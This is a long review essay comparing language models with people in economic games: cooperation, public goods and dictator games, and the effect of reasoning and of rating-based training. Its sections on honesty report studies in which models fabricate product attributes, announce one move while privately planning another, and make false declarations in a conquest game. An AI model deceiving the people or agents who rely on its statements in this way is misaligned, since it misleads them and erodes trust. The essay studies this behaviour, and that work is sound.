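Llama's similarity to people depended heavily on the calibration. When the researchers asked Llama only for its choice, the answers looked almost random. They then let it write a long answer and had Qwen extract the choice, added instructions to compare the payoffs step by step, and finally had Qwen reject answers with faulty logic. Llama's pattern closely resembled people's only after the last step. The researchers repeated rejected games until an answer passed, but switched the filter off for some games that kept failing.

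The team chose the versions of the instructions and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T. High cooperation in those games is also the clearest feature of the human data, so part of the resemblance to people comes from this selection. They have registered predictions for 320 new games that people have yet to play, which will be a fairer test.

### Do models adjust as people do?

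People cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. In a 2022 experiment, players cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small open models the same payoffs. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi Mini reversed the human pattern, cooperating 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. The study was small, and its prompt told the models that they were people with a limited ability to work out the best strategy.

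Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, found a similar reversal in groups. They arranged copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a ring, where each copy played with its nearest neighbours and made a single choice for all of them. In the human experiment they copied, fixed neighbours sustained cooperation if its benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and cooperation was lower when the experimenters reshuffled the players every round.

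GPT-4 cooperated more in the reshuffled groups than in the fixed ring, so it doesn't seem to have used stable neighbours to build cooperation. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50 per cent of the time, whatever the benefits and the number of neighbours. Han and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise the network they are in, but GPT-4 does seem to have reacted to payoffs and recent defections. It cooperated more when the benefits were high relative to the number of neighbours, and in a separate test with four neighbours, its cooperation collapsed when three of them began to defect.

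In repeated public goods games, people typically begin by contributing about half their money and then contribute less each round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared human data from one such experiment with versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. Like people, the models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but announcing the last round made no difference. Such a model could look quite human in the first round but much more generous than people by the tenth.

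*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept the units they had left. If it fell short, there was a probability p that everyone lost them all.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, so if everyone pays it, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Paying is better for the group when

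20 > 40 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. In the original experiment with these rules, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

Four of the five models tested contributed about the same amount at every risk of disaster above zero, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. At zero risk, the pool protects nobody and the contributions are lost, so neither self-interest nor concern for others gives a reason to contribute. Extreme caution about a disaster, which leaves a player with nothing, therefore can't explain the contributions. The table shows average contributions in groups of six copies of one model, first with the basic prompt and then with a neutral prompt that stated that only the player's own final cash mattered.

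| Model | No risk, basic prompt | No risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The basic prompt's statement that the group "must" reach the target seems to explain little of the wasted payments, because neutral wording without a stated goal barely reduced them. Stating the goal reduced them for every model that had wasted money except Grok 4.20. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high.

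When Huynh and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna in separate sessions which strategy paid more, the models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk. Poor arithmetic alone therefore doesn't explain why their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split of the target may serve as an obvious default.

Last-round defection isn't always strategic either. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups nearly always fell just short of the target. It skipped the final contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it. Groups made up entirely of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of the players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

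### More cooperative than which people?

The human cooperation rate of 37 per cent that Affonso uses comes from one-shot games, whereas the models played ten rounds and knew that their partner could respond. Of the 25 models, 14 cooperated more than 37 per cent of the time. Only six exceeded the 56.1 per cent rate of people with fixed partners in the 100-round experiment, two of them by less than a percentage point. That standard is probably too high, because the longer game also had a smaller reward for defecting. The right comparison would be with people who played Affonso's games against the same partners, but nobody has collected that data.

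The claim that models cooperate more than people is true of particular models in particular games, but not of models as a class, whichever plausible human baseline is used. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time, while the lowest rate that Gächter and colleagues found among people in any of their eight prisoner's dilemmas was 28 per cent. Anthropic's larger models probably cooperate more than most people, at least with partners who cooperate first. GPT-4 also cooperated more than people in the 2023 tests that made the claim famous.

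## Do models tell the truth when a lie would pay?

Models often send false messages when lying would raise their payoff, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on sharing and cooperation. Economists have a standard game for measuring lies, but no published study seems to have used it to compare language models with human senders. The closest tests use other games, mostly without human players, and differ in what they count as a lie.

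### Four kinds of lie

In the sender-receiver game that Uri Gneezy introduced in *Deception* (2005), two options pay different amounts to the sender and the receiver, and only the sender knows the amounts. She tells the receiver either that option A would earn him more than option B, or the reverse. He then picks an option for both of them. Gneezy used three sets of payoffs:

| Option A pays sender / receiver | Option B pays sender / receiver | Sender's gain from a lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
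|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | $10 | $10 | 52% |

A sender who cared only about her own payoff and expected the receiver to believe her would lie in all three cases. People lied about half as often when the same $1 gain cost the receiver $10. With the receiver's loss still at $10, they lied three times as often when their own gain rose from $1 to $10. They seem to weigh their own gain against the harm to the receiver.

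Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy extended the game in 2012 and sorted lies by who gains from them. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) describes the rules of this version. The sender sees the roll of a die and tells the receiver a number. The receiver then guesses the roll. If the guess is correct, both are paid according to option A; otherwise, they are paid according to option B.

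The payoffs in the next table are illustrative and assume that option A pays each player $10. The lying rates come from *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018), a meta-analysis of 8,728 choices in 65 experimental treatments.

| Kind of lie | Option B pays sender / receiver | Men who lied | Women who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish ("black lie") | $15 / $5 | 64% | 56% |
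| Altruistic ("altruistic white lie") | $8 / $15 | 24% | 17% |
| Mutually beneficial ("Pareto white lie") | $15 / $15 | 74% | 71% |
| Spiteful | $8 / $5 | no data | no data |

The selfish rates are higher than any of Gneezy's, so a single figure for how often people lie would mean little without the payoffs.

The mutually beneficial lie is the most informative of the four. Someone who refuses to tell a selfish lie may dislike lying or may not want to hurt the receiver. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out that when a lie would help both players, kindness and self-interest both favour it, so a dislike of lying is the main reason left for telling the truth. More than a quarter of people still told the truth, though this figure comes from only nine treatments, eight of them from Capraro's own research group.

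A true message can also be an attempt to deceive. In the die game, a receiver who distrusts the message picks one of the other five numbers. That pick is certain to be wrong if the message was true, and has a one in five chance of being right if it was false. A sender who wants option B and expects not to be believed should therefore tell the truth. Economists call this sophisticated deception, and some experimenters rule it out by giving the receiver no choice.

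The equilibrium prediction takes account of this. Suppose option B pays the sender s dollars more than option A, and the receiver believes the message with probability q. Then

- telling the truth gains her (1 − q) × s
- lying gains her q × s + (1 − q) × 4/5 × s.

The two are equal when q is one sixth. The same reasoning for the receiver shows that the sender tells the truth one time in six, so her message is no more informative than a random guess. In Capraro's data, people who could tell a selfish lie told the truth about 40 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since he pooled several versions of the game and some have a different equilibrium, but people seem more honest than self-interest predicts.

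We can't infer a model's honesty from its generosity, because even in people the relationship between the two depends on who would benefit from the lie. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) reports that people who gave more in the dictator game, or cooperated more, were less willing to tell a mutually beneficial lie but more willing to tell an altruistic one. Researchers could easily give models the same text that human senders read, and the version with a mutually beneficial lie would show whether models have any reluctance to lie beyond concern for the receiver.

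### An adviser who wants a higher number

The closest published test uses a model of communication that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proposed in 1982. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver wants this number to match the true one, while the sender wants it to be higher by a known amount b, called the bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they wanted. The sender is like a salesperson who knows how good a product is and wants the customer to think it is slightly better.

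Suppose the true number is 0.40 and b is 0.12, so the sender would like the receiver to choose 0.52. If receivers believed exact numbers, senders would inflate them, so only vaguer messages can be credible. When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. The cutoff is 0.26 because a sender who sees exactly that number would like the receiver to choose 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so she has no reason to prefer either message. A smaller bias allows more credible messages, up to seven when b is 0.01.

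Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the sender at five levels of bias, including zero. Every model reported the true number when the bias was zero, and most reported the true number plus the bias when it was positive. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

A receiver who knows the habit can subtract the bias, so such messages reveal almost everything to him. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 for positive biases, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration,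 and the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as excess truthfulness. I think that is too generous, because if the true number is 0.40 and the model writes 0.52, a receiver who believes the message chooses exactly what the sender wanted. Human receivers may well believe it. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives. It also notes that human senders, like the models, reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. Whether the models reveal more than people would is unknown, because no people played this version of the game.

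Most messages were bare numbers, so 0.52 could also have been a recommendation about what to choose rather than a lie about what the model saw. A test that required a full sentence, such as "the true number is 0.52", would remove the ambiguity.

The models behaved almost the same whether they were told that honesty was important or told to maximise their payoff. A hint about strategy had more effect on the reasoning models. When the prompt stated how many vague messages the equilibrium allows, they named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models could therefore work out the equilibrium but didn't use it without the hint.

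General appeals to honesty also had little effect in a simulated market. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six wordings of an honesty instruction, from a polite request to a checklist, on models playing merchants who competed for sales and could invent product attributes. When the prompt stressed winning, the models fabricated at rates of 82 to 99 per cent without an honesty instruction and 43 to 93 per cent with one. The only wording that helped much was a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked on only two of the four models, lowering the rate to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

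This test has the clearest selfish lies of any here, because a false product description misstates a fact that the researchers can check and helps the seller at the buyer's expense. Those two models' response to the warning suggests that they were reacting more to the consequences of lying than to any rule against it.

### Saying one thing and playing another

Other researchers let a player talk before a game and then check whether her move matches her message. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to cooperate and then defect. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lie earns her 5 points if her partner believes it and cooperates. It fails against a purely selfish partner, who would defect whatever she said.

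Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do large language models exhibit spontaneous rational deception?*, had 18 models send a message about their move before playing two-player games of this kind. The models were more likely to misrepresent their moves when a false message could benefit them, and models with better reasoning ability tended to do this more. Weaker reasoners may be honest only because they can't work out when a false message would benefit them, so the link doesn't necessarily mean that better reasoners are less committed to honesty.

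Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five players. In three of the games, players choose between two options, such as volunteering for a costly task or leaving it to others, and in the other three they pick a number from 0 to 5, such as their contribution in a public goods game. On average across models and games, players made a different move from the one they had publicly announced in 56.6 per cent of cases, which the researchers count as lies.

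The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make them, and tested every possible announcement in turn. The prompt stated what the model had "publicly announced", what the others had announced, and that the model's goal was to maximise its payout. This gives every model the same opportunities to break its word, which makes the models easy to compare. But a model that departs from an announcement it never made hasn't lied in the ordinary sense, and at most has declined to keep a promise that someone else attributed to it.

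The study's definition of a lie includes breaking your word in a way that helps everyone. In one of the researchers' examples, three players fish in a lake, and if they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the other players have announced four each. If they all keep their word, the total is ten and everyone loses. If the model catches only one, the lake survives and all three are better off, but the study counts this as a "win-win" lie.

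Because each assigned announcement comes up equally often, the headline figure can be compared with the rate for a player who ignores its announcements completely. That player's move would differ from its announcement in half of the cases in a two-option game and five sixths in a six-option game, which averages 66.7 per cent over the six games. The table compares the models with this figure. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often a model that departed from its announcement did not mention the announcement in its stated reasoning.

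| Player | Departed from the announcement | Departures that never mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| *Player who ignores its announcement* | *66.7%* | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

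GPT-5 mini matched the benchmark exactly at all three group sizes. It seems to have chosen the best move regardless of what it had announced. Seven of the nine models departed from their announcements less often than such a player would, so the announcements appear to have had some influence on their moves. Only Qwen3-30B usually did what it had announced.

In some games, the measure also doesn't separate honesty from cooperation. A player who never contributes to the public goods game will break five out of six announcements, because only an announcement of zero matches what it does. Four of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, broke their announcements at about that rate, which free riding would explain without any dishonesty.

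Shi and colleagues found that models broke a promise 73 per cent of the time when doing so would help them without hurting the group, and 38 per cent of the time when it would help them at the group's expense. They conclude that models are more willing to break a promise when nobody suffers, much as people lie more readily when both sides gain. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the two opportunities mostly arose in different games, and when a model had both, it could take only one.

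The 56.6 per cent also cannot be compared with the human rates for selfish lies, although it happens to be close to them. The study had no human players, and nobody knows how often people would keep a promise that an experimenter had made for them.

### False declarations in a game of conquest

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, gave models more opportunity to deceive. Their agents build industry and armies from blocks that stand for resources, and all depend on a shared biosphere that industry can use up. An agent with more military blocks than a neighbour can attack that neighbour and take some of its industry. Before acting, agents declare whom they plan to attack, and the researchers compare these declarations with what the agents then do.

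Agents made false declarations even when their instructions didn't explicitly allow lying, and made more when the instructions did. The increase came mainly from bluffs and diversions, and much less from backstabbing.

Models therefore don't need permission to make false declarations. But in a game about conquest, a player may reasonably assume that threats and feints are part of the contest. The researchers also misled the agents about the rules, telling them that green industry would restore the biosphere when it only slowed the damage. Agents could easily have changed their plans when those based on this belief went wrong, although it is unclear how many of the false declarations this explains. The study compared the agents only with simple programs that followed fixed rules, so it can't show whether people would make more honest declarations.

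### Bluffs, changed plans and lies

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand is trying to deceive, but few people would call her a liar, because everyone at the table has accepted bluffing as part of the game. The games differ in how closely the deception in them fits this definition of a lie.

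A false message in Gneezy's game fits the definition of a lie well, because the sender knows which option pays the receiver more and her message is a statement of fact, true or false when she sends it. The invented product attributes fit too. A declaration about one's next move is different because it describes an intention. A speaker who meant it and then changed her mind has been inconsistent but hasn't lied, and comparing the message with the move can't distinguish her from a speaker who lied.

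The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of whether they knew they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, score the reasoning behind 20,428 departures from an announcement. About half of the departures came with no mention of the announcement, and the share was above half for only three of the nine models. These counts support a weaker claim than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models break promises without showing any awareness of it. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so failing to mention a promise is weak evidence that the model had overlooked it.

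Some of the reasoning does suggest deliberate deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught five fish after supposedly announcing that it would catch none, and explained that it had made the announcement to encourage the others to catch more. But the researchers had written the announcement, so the model had invented this motive to fit a statement it never made. In another example, Qwen3-30B wrote that it should honour its promise to catch nothing and that zero was the best choice, yet its recorded catch was five. That looks like confusion, or perhaps a recording error, rather than a plan to deceive.

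*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, provides better evidence of intent because it asked models for their plans in advance. Three models wrote a private plan, made their own public announcement and then moved, over ten rounds. When the move differed from the announcement, the private plan had usually already included the deviation. In two of the games, this was true of more than 96 per cent of the deviations by GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. These models announced one thing while planning another, which is much closer to lying than anything in the one-shot study. However, asking for a private plan and then a public announcement may itself suggest that the two should differ.

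According to the one-shot study, models that break assigned promises would probably also break their own. Later results support this only partly, because the same model always kept its word in some games and almost always broke it in others. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, which led to payoff gaps of up to 5 points that lasted through all ten rounds. A model that treats announcements as empty talk may not be deceiving its partner deliberately, but a partner who relies on them loses just as much.

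Agents can also mislead by withholding information. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, describes a resource-gathering simulation in which agents could say whatever they liked and did not have to announce anything. The deception they planned in advance consisted of withholding information the others would have wanted. A count of false messages would miss this, as would the sender-receiver game, because it requires the sender to say something.

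## Why do models give and cooperate as they do?

No single explanation fits all the results. The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot probably matters a great deal, but researchers have rarely isolated which part of it is responsible. The five main candidate explanations can all be partly true, though they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models imitate the human text they learned from | Choices vary about as much as people's, even before any further training |
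| Models recall published experiments | Choices match reported averages or textbook answers, but only in familiar games |
| Training on human ratings or written principles rewards considerate answers | Generosity grows and variety shrinks after this training |
| Models play a helpful assistant | Choices change sharply when the prompt assigns a different role |
| Models trained to reason calculate what pays | They defect in one-shot games and cooperate in repeated games only while it pays |

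### Before and after training on ratings

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it written by people. They then train this base model to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters, or another model applying written principles, judge good. If models play as they do because they imitate people, the base model should already play like people.

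*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their further-trained versions predicted people's choices in games. The models did not play the games. The human data covered 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, the researchers compared the probability the model gave each option with what the person chose. Base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Models therefore seem to learn a good deal from human text alone about how people respond to one another, and further training seems to obscure some of it.

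Shapira and colleagues explain the loss with a known result about training on ratings. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(rating / k),

where k sets how closely the model must stay to its original answers. Suppose a base model cooperates 45 per cent of the time, like the students in the first large comparison, and raters score cooperation 2.6k higher than defection. The odds of cooperating rise about 13-fold, and the trained model cooperates 92 per cent of the time, as GPT-4 did. The rating gap is invented, but the example shows how one process could produce both high cooperation and a narrow range of answers.

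The same process would increase defection if raters preferred the textbook answer. In a separate set of 2,416 one-shot games, the further-trained version predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 pairs, and its predictions were usually closer to the equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues say that training pushes models towards "normative" behaviour, but they use the word for both socially approved and equilibrium choices, which are opposites in the prisoner's dilemma. Their study can't show which version would cooperate more as a player. Having both versions play the same games would test this directly.

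### Recall of published experiments

Models' training data certainly includes material about these games. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning includes references to past ultimatum experiments, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that further-trained models do well on one-shot games partly because such games are common in training data. But models rarely reproduce the published averages. For example, none of the twelve small models Bin Tareaf tested came close to the human average in the dictator game.

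Recall is also hard to rule out. A model that is generous or defects could be repeating something it has read, because the literature contains both reports of generous people and proofs that selfish players defect. A better test keeps the familiar setting and changes the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this by using both the prisoner's dilemma and a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does.

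Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time in the harmony game. GPT-4o explained one defection by saying that both players had defected in the previous round, so it was safer to defect again. That reasoning makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma but is a mistake in the harmony game. These models seem to have applied a stock response to a game that looked familiar, whether or not they learned that response from published experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, so they evidently took the changed payoffs into account.

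### The assistant's role

Assigning a model a different role can greatly change how it plays. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models told to be selfish or competitive consistently gave nothing in the dictator game, while those told to be cooperative or altruistic gave the most.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured where a model's default falls between these extremes. They had Llama 3.1 8B divide $100. It gave 49.1 per cent as "a generous decision maker", 22.1 per cent as "a selfish decision maker" and 46.4 per cent as just "a decision maker". The last figure is about 90 per cent of the way from the selfish one to the generous one, as one would expect if a model without a role acts as a considerate assistant by default.

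This can happen even when the prompt doesn't mention an assistant. Affonso gave the models no standing instructions, and Anthropic's larger models still cooperated about 70 per cent of the time. The habit would therefore have to come from training. That makes it hard to separate from the effect of ratings, because developers train models to be helpful and to please raters at the same time.

The two explanations differ most clearly when a model acts for someone. A helpful assistant should favour the person it serves, while a model that has learned to prefer equal splits should recommend them to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B fits the assistant explanation better, because it gave away nearly everything when playing for itself against an AI but recommended low offers when advising a person.

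### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In a 2012 experiment, people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than people who took their time. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues called this "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", an interpretation that other researchers dispute. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models show the same pattern.

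In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game in which each of four players contributed either all of their 100 points or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

This is good evidence that reasoning changed the choice, because the model and the game stayed the same. But the researchers had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, and the last step in their example was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a goal that wasn't in the game's instructions. In that trial, the model assumed that it should look after itself, as well as working out the consequences more carefully.

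Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies, running 100 trials per game. The table shows the results for the three cooperation games, with the ordinary model's result first.

| Models compared | Dictator game: average gift | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
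| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Every reasoning version gave and cooperated less, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's cooperation barely changed, and Claude was the only model in which the researchers switched reasoning on and off. The other pairs compare two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

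"Greed" is also a doubtful description of the reasoning models' play. The selfish choice is easiest to find in the dictator game, yet these models gave away 28 to 42 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could have defected because they doubted that the partner would cooperate. Each player got 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected, while a lone defector got 300 and the cooperator nothing. A player who dislikes inequality, with α and β both 0.6 in the Fehr–Schmidt model, would give half as a dictator but would cooperate here only if she thought the partner at least 78 per cent likely to do the same. Li and Shirado told the models in the prompt that the "trust level" was uncertain, which may have encouraged such doubts.

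The other three games measured punishment. In the ultimatum game, models named the smallest offer they would accept. In the second game, they could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had not returned their generosity. In the third, they could do the same to a player who had taken points from someone else. Li and Shirado interpret giving up points to punish as enforcing a norm of cooperation.

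A purely selfish player would never pay to punish in a one-shot game, because punishment brings no later benefit. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models did punish less than their ordinary counterparts. When someone else was the victim, OpenAI's reasoning model punished 59 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for its ordinary model, and Google's punished 81 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 wasn't maximising its own points, because it punished in all 100 trials, even though it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. It also demanded 22 per cent in the ultimatum game, compared with 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

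Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last. Groups of GPT-4o gained an average of 3,932 points and groups of o1 gained 740. These figures appear to be a group's joint gain from the pot, which can't exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o gradually stopped contributing. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell below 50 per cent.

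Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback produces the spontaneous giving. They attribute the calculated greed to reasoning techniques with roots in programs for poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test either idea, and the poker explanation seems unnecessary, because any competent calculation of a player's own payoff recommends defecting in a one-shot dilemma.

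### Free-riding when players can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, modelled on a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishment and one that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and the group's members shared it equally. In the first group, a player could also spend one token to give another player one token or take away three.

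| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
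| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

People contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama matched them. The five reasoning versions, all from OpenAI, contributed less than the four ordinary models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may impair cooperation.

Their results for o3-mini show the opposite trend. OpenAI lets users choose how much this model reasons, and its contributions rose with each increase in effort. At high effort, both free-riding and punishment lowered its payoff. Each token a player spends on punishment takes three from the target. Under the game's rules, contributions of 12.6 tokens would have produced a payoff of about 47.5 without punishment. The actual payoff was 37, less than the 40 that everyone would have earned by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so the trend needs confirming.

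The other models mostly used rewards. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Training models to be considerate might explain this difference. It would not be expected if the models were imitating people or recalling the original experiment.

The models also had to justify each decision. Models whose cooperation grew over time mentioned the group's benefit far more often, while models that moved towards defection more often mentioned free-riding or the equilibrium. These explanations fit the choices but are weak evidence of what caused them.

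### Reasoning models that still cooperate

Tests of newer models don't support a general rule that reasoning reduces cooperation. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 per cent compared with 31.0.

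The repeated format may explain much of the difference from Li and Shirado's one-shot results, because a player who calculates well has reason to cooperate while the partner can still respond. An experiment by de Melo and colleagues supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs. They cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous program that rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but in only 18 per cent with one designed to exploit them. Their overall cooperation rates were between 52 and 57 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o and 57 per cent for Claude 3.5.

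The last round separates calculation from other motives. Against the generous program, GPT-5.2 always defected, as the calculation explanation predicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the program had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the facial expressions the researchers showed it. All three models can reason, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. Reasoning helps a model find the best move for a given goal, but the models seem to have had different goals.

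De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the older and newer models also differ in training data and size. Even with their thinking reduced, the newer models did better in the harmony game than the older ones. This suggests that some of the improvement came from training, not from deliberation during the game.

### Changing a model's giving from the inside

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of giving inside a model. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents the text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool, re-expresses the list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of these correspond to recognisable ideas, such as splitting something equally. The researchers proceeded as follows:

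1. They ran the dictator game with two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish", and subtracted one internal state from the other at each layer.
2. They scored every feature by how much it contributed to this difference.
3. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts and kept features that always scored highly and in the same direction. The top 2,048 were 0.024 per cent of all the features.
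4. They ran the generous prompt again but replaced the values of chosen features with those from the selfish prompt, then did the reverse.
5. They combined the most relevant features into a single adjustment, which they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state under any prompt.

Swapping the features' values moved the gifts strongly in the expected directions. Most of the effect came from 328 features that had been more active on multi-step reasoning tasks than on quick judgements. Setting these to their "selfish" values reduced gifts under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, or 38 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. Doing the same to 328 features picked at random from the less relevant candidates reduced gifts by only 0.6 points.

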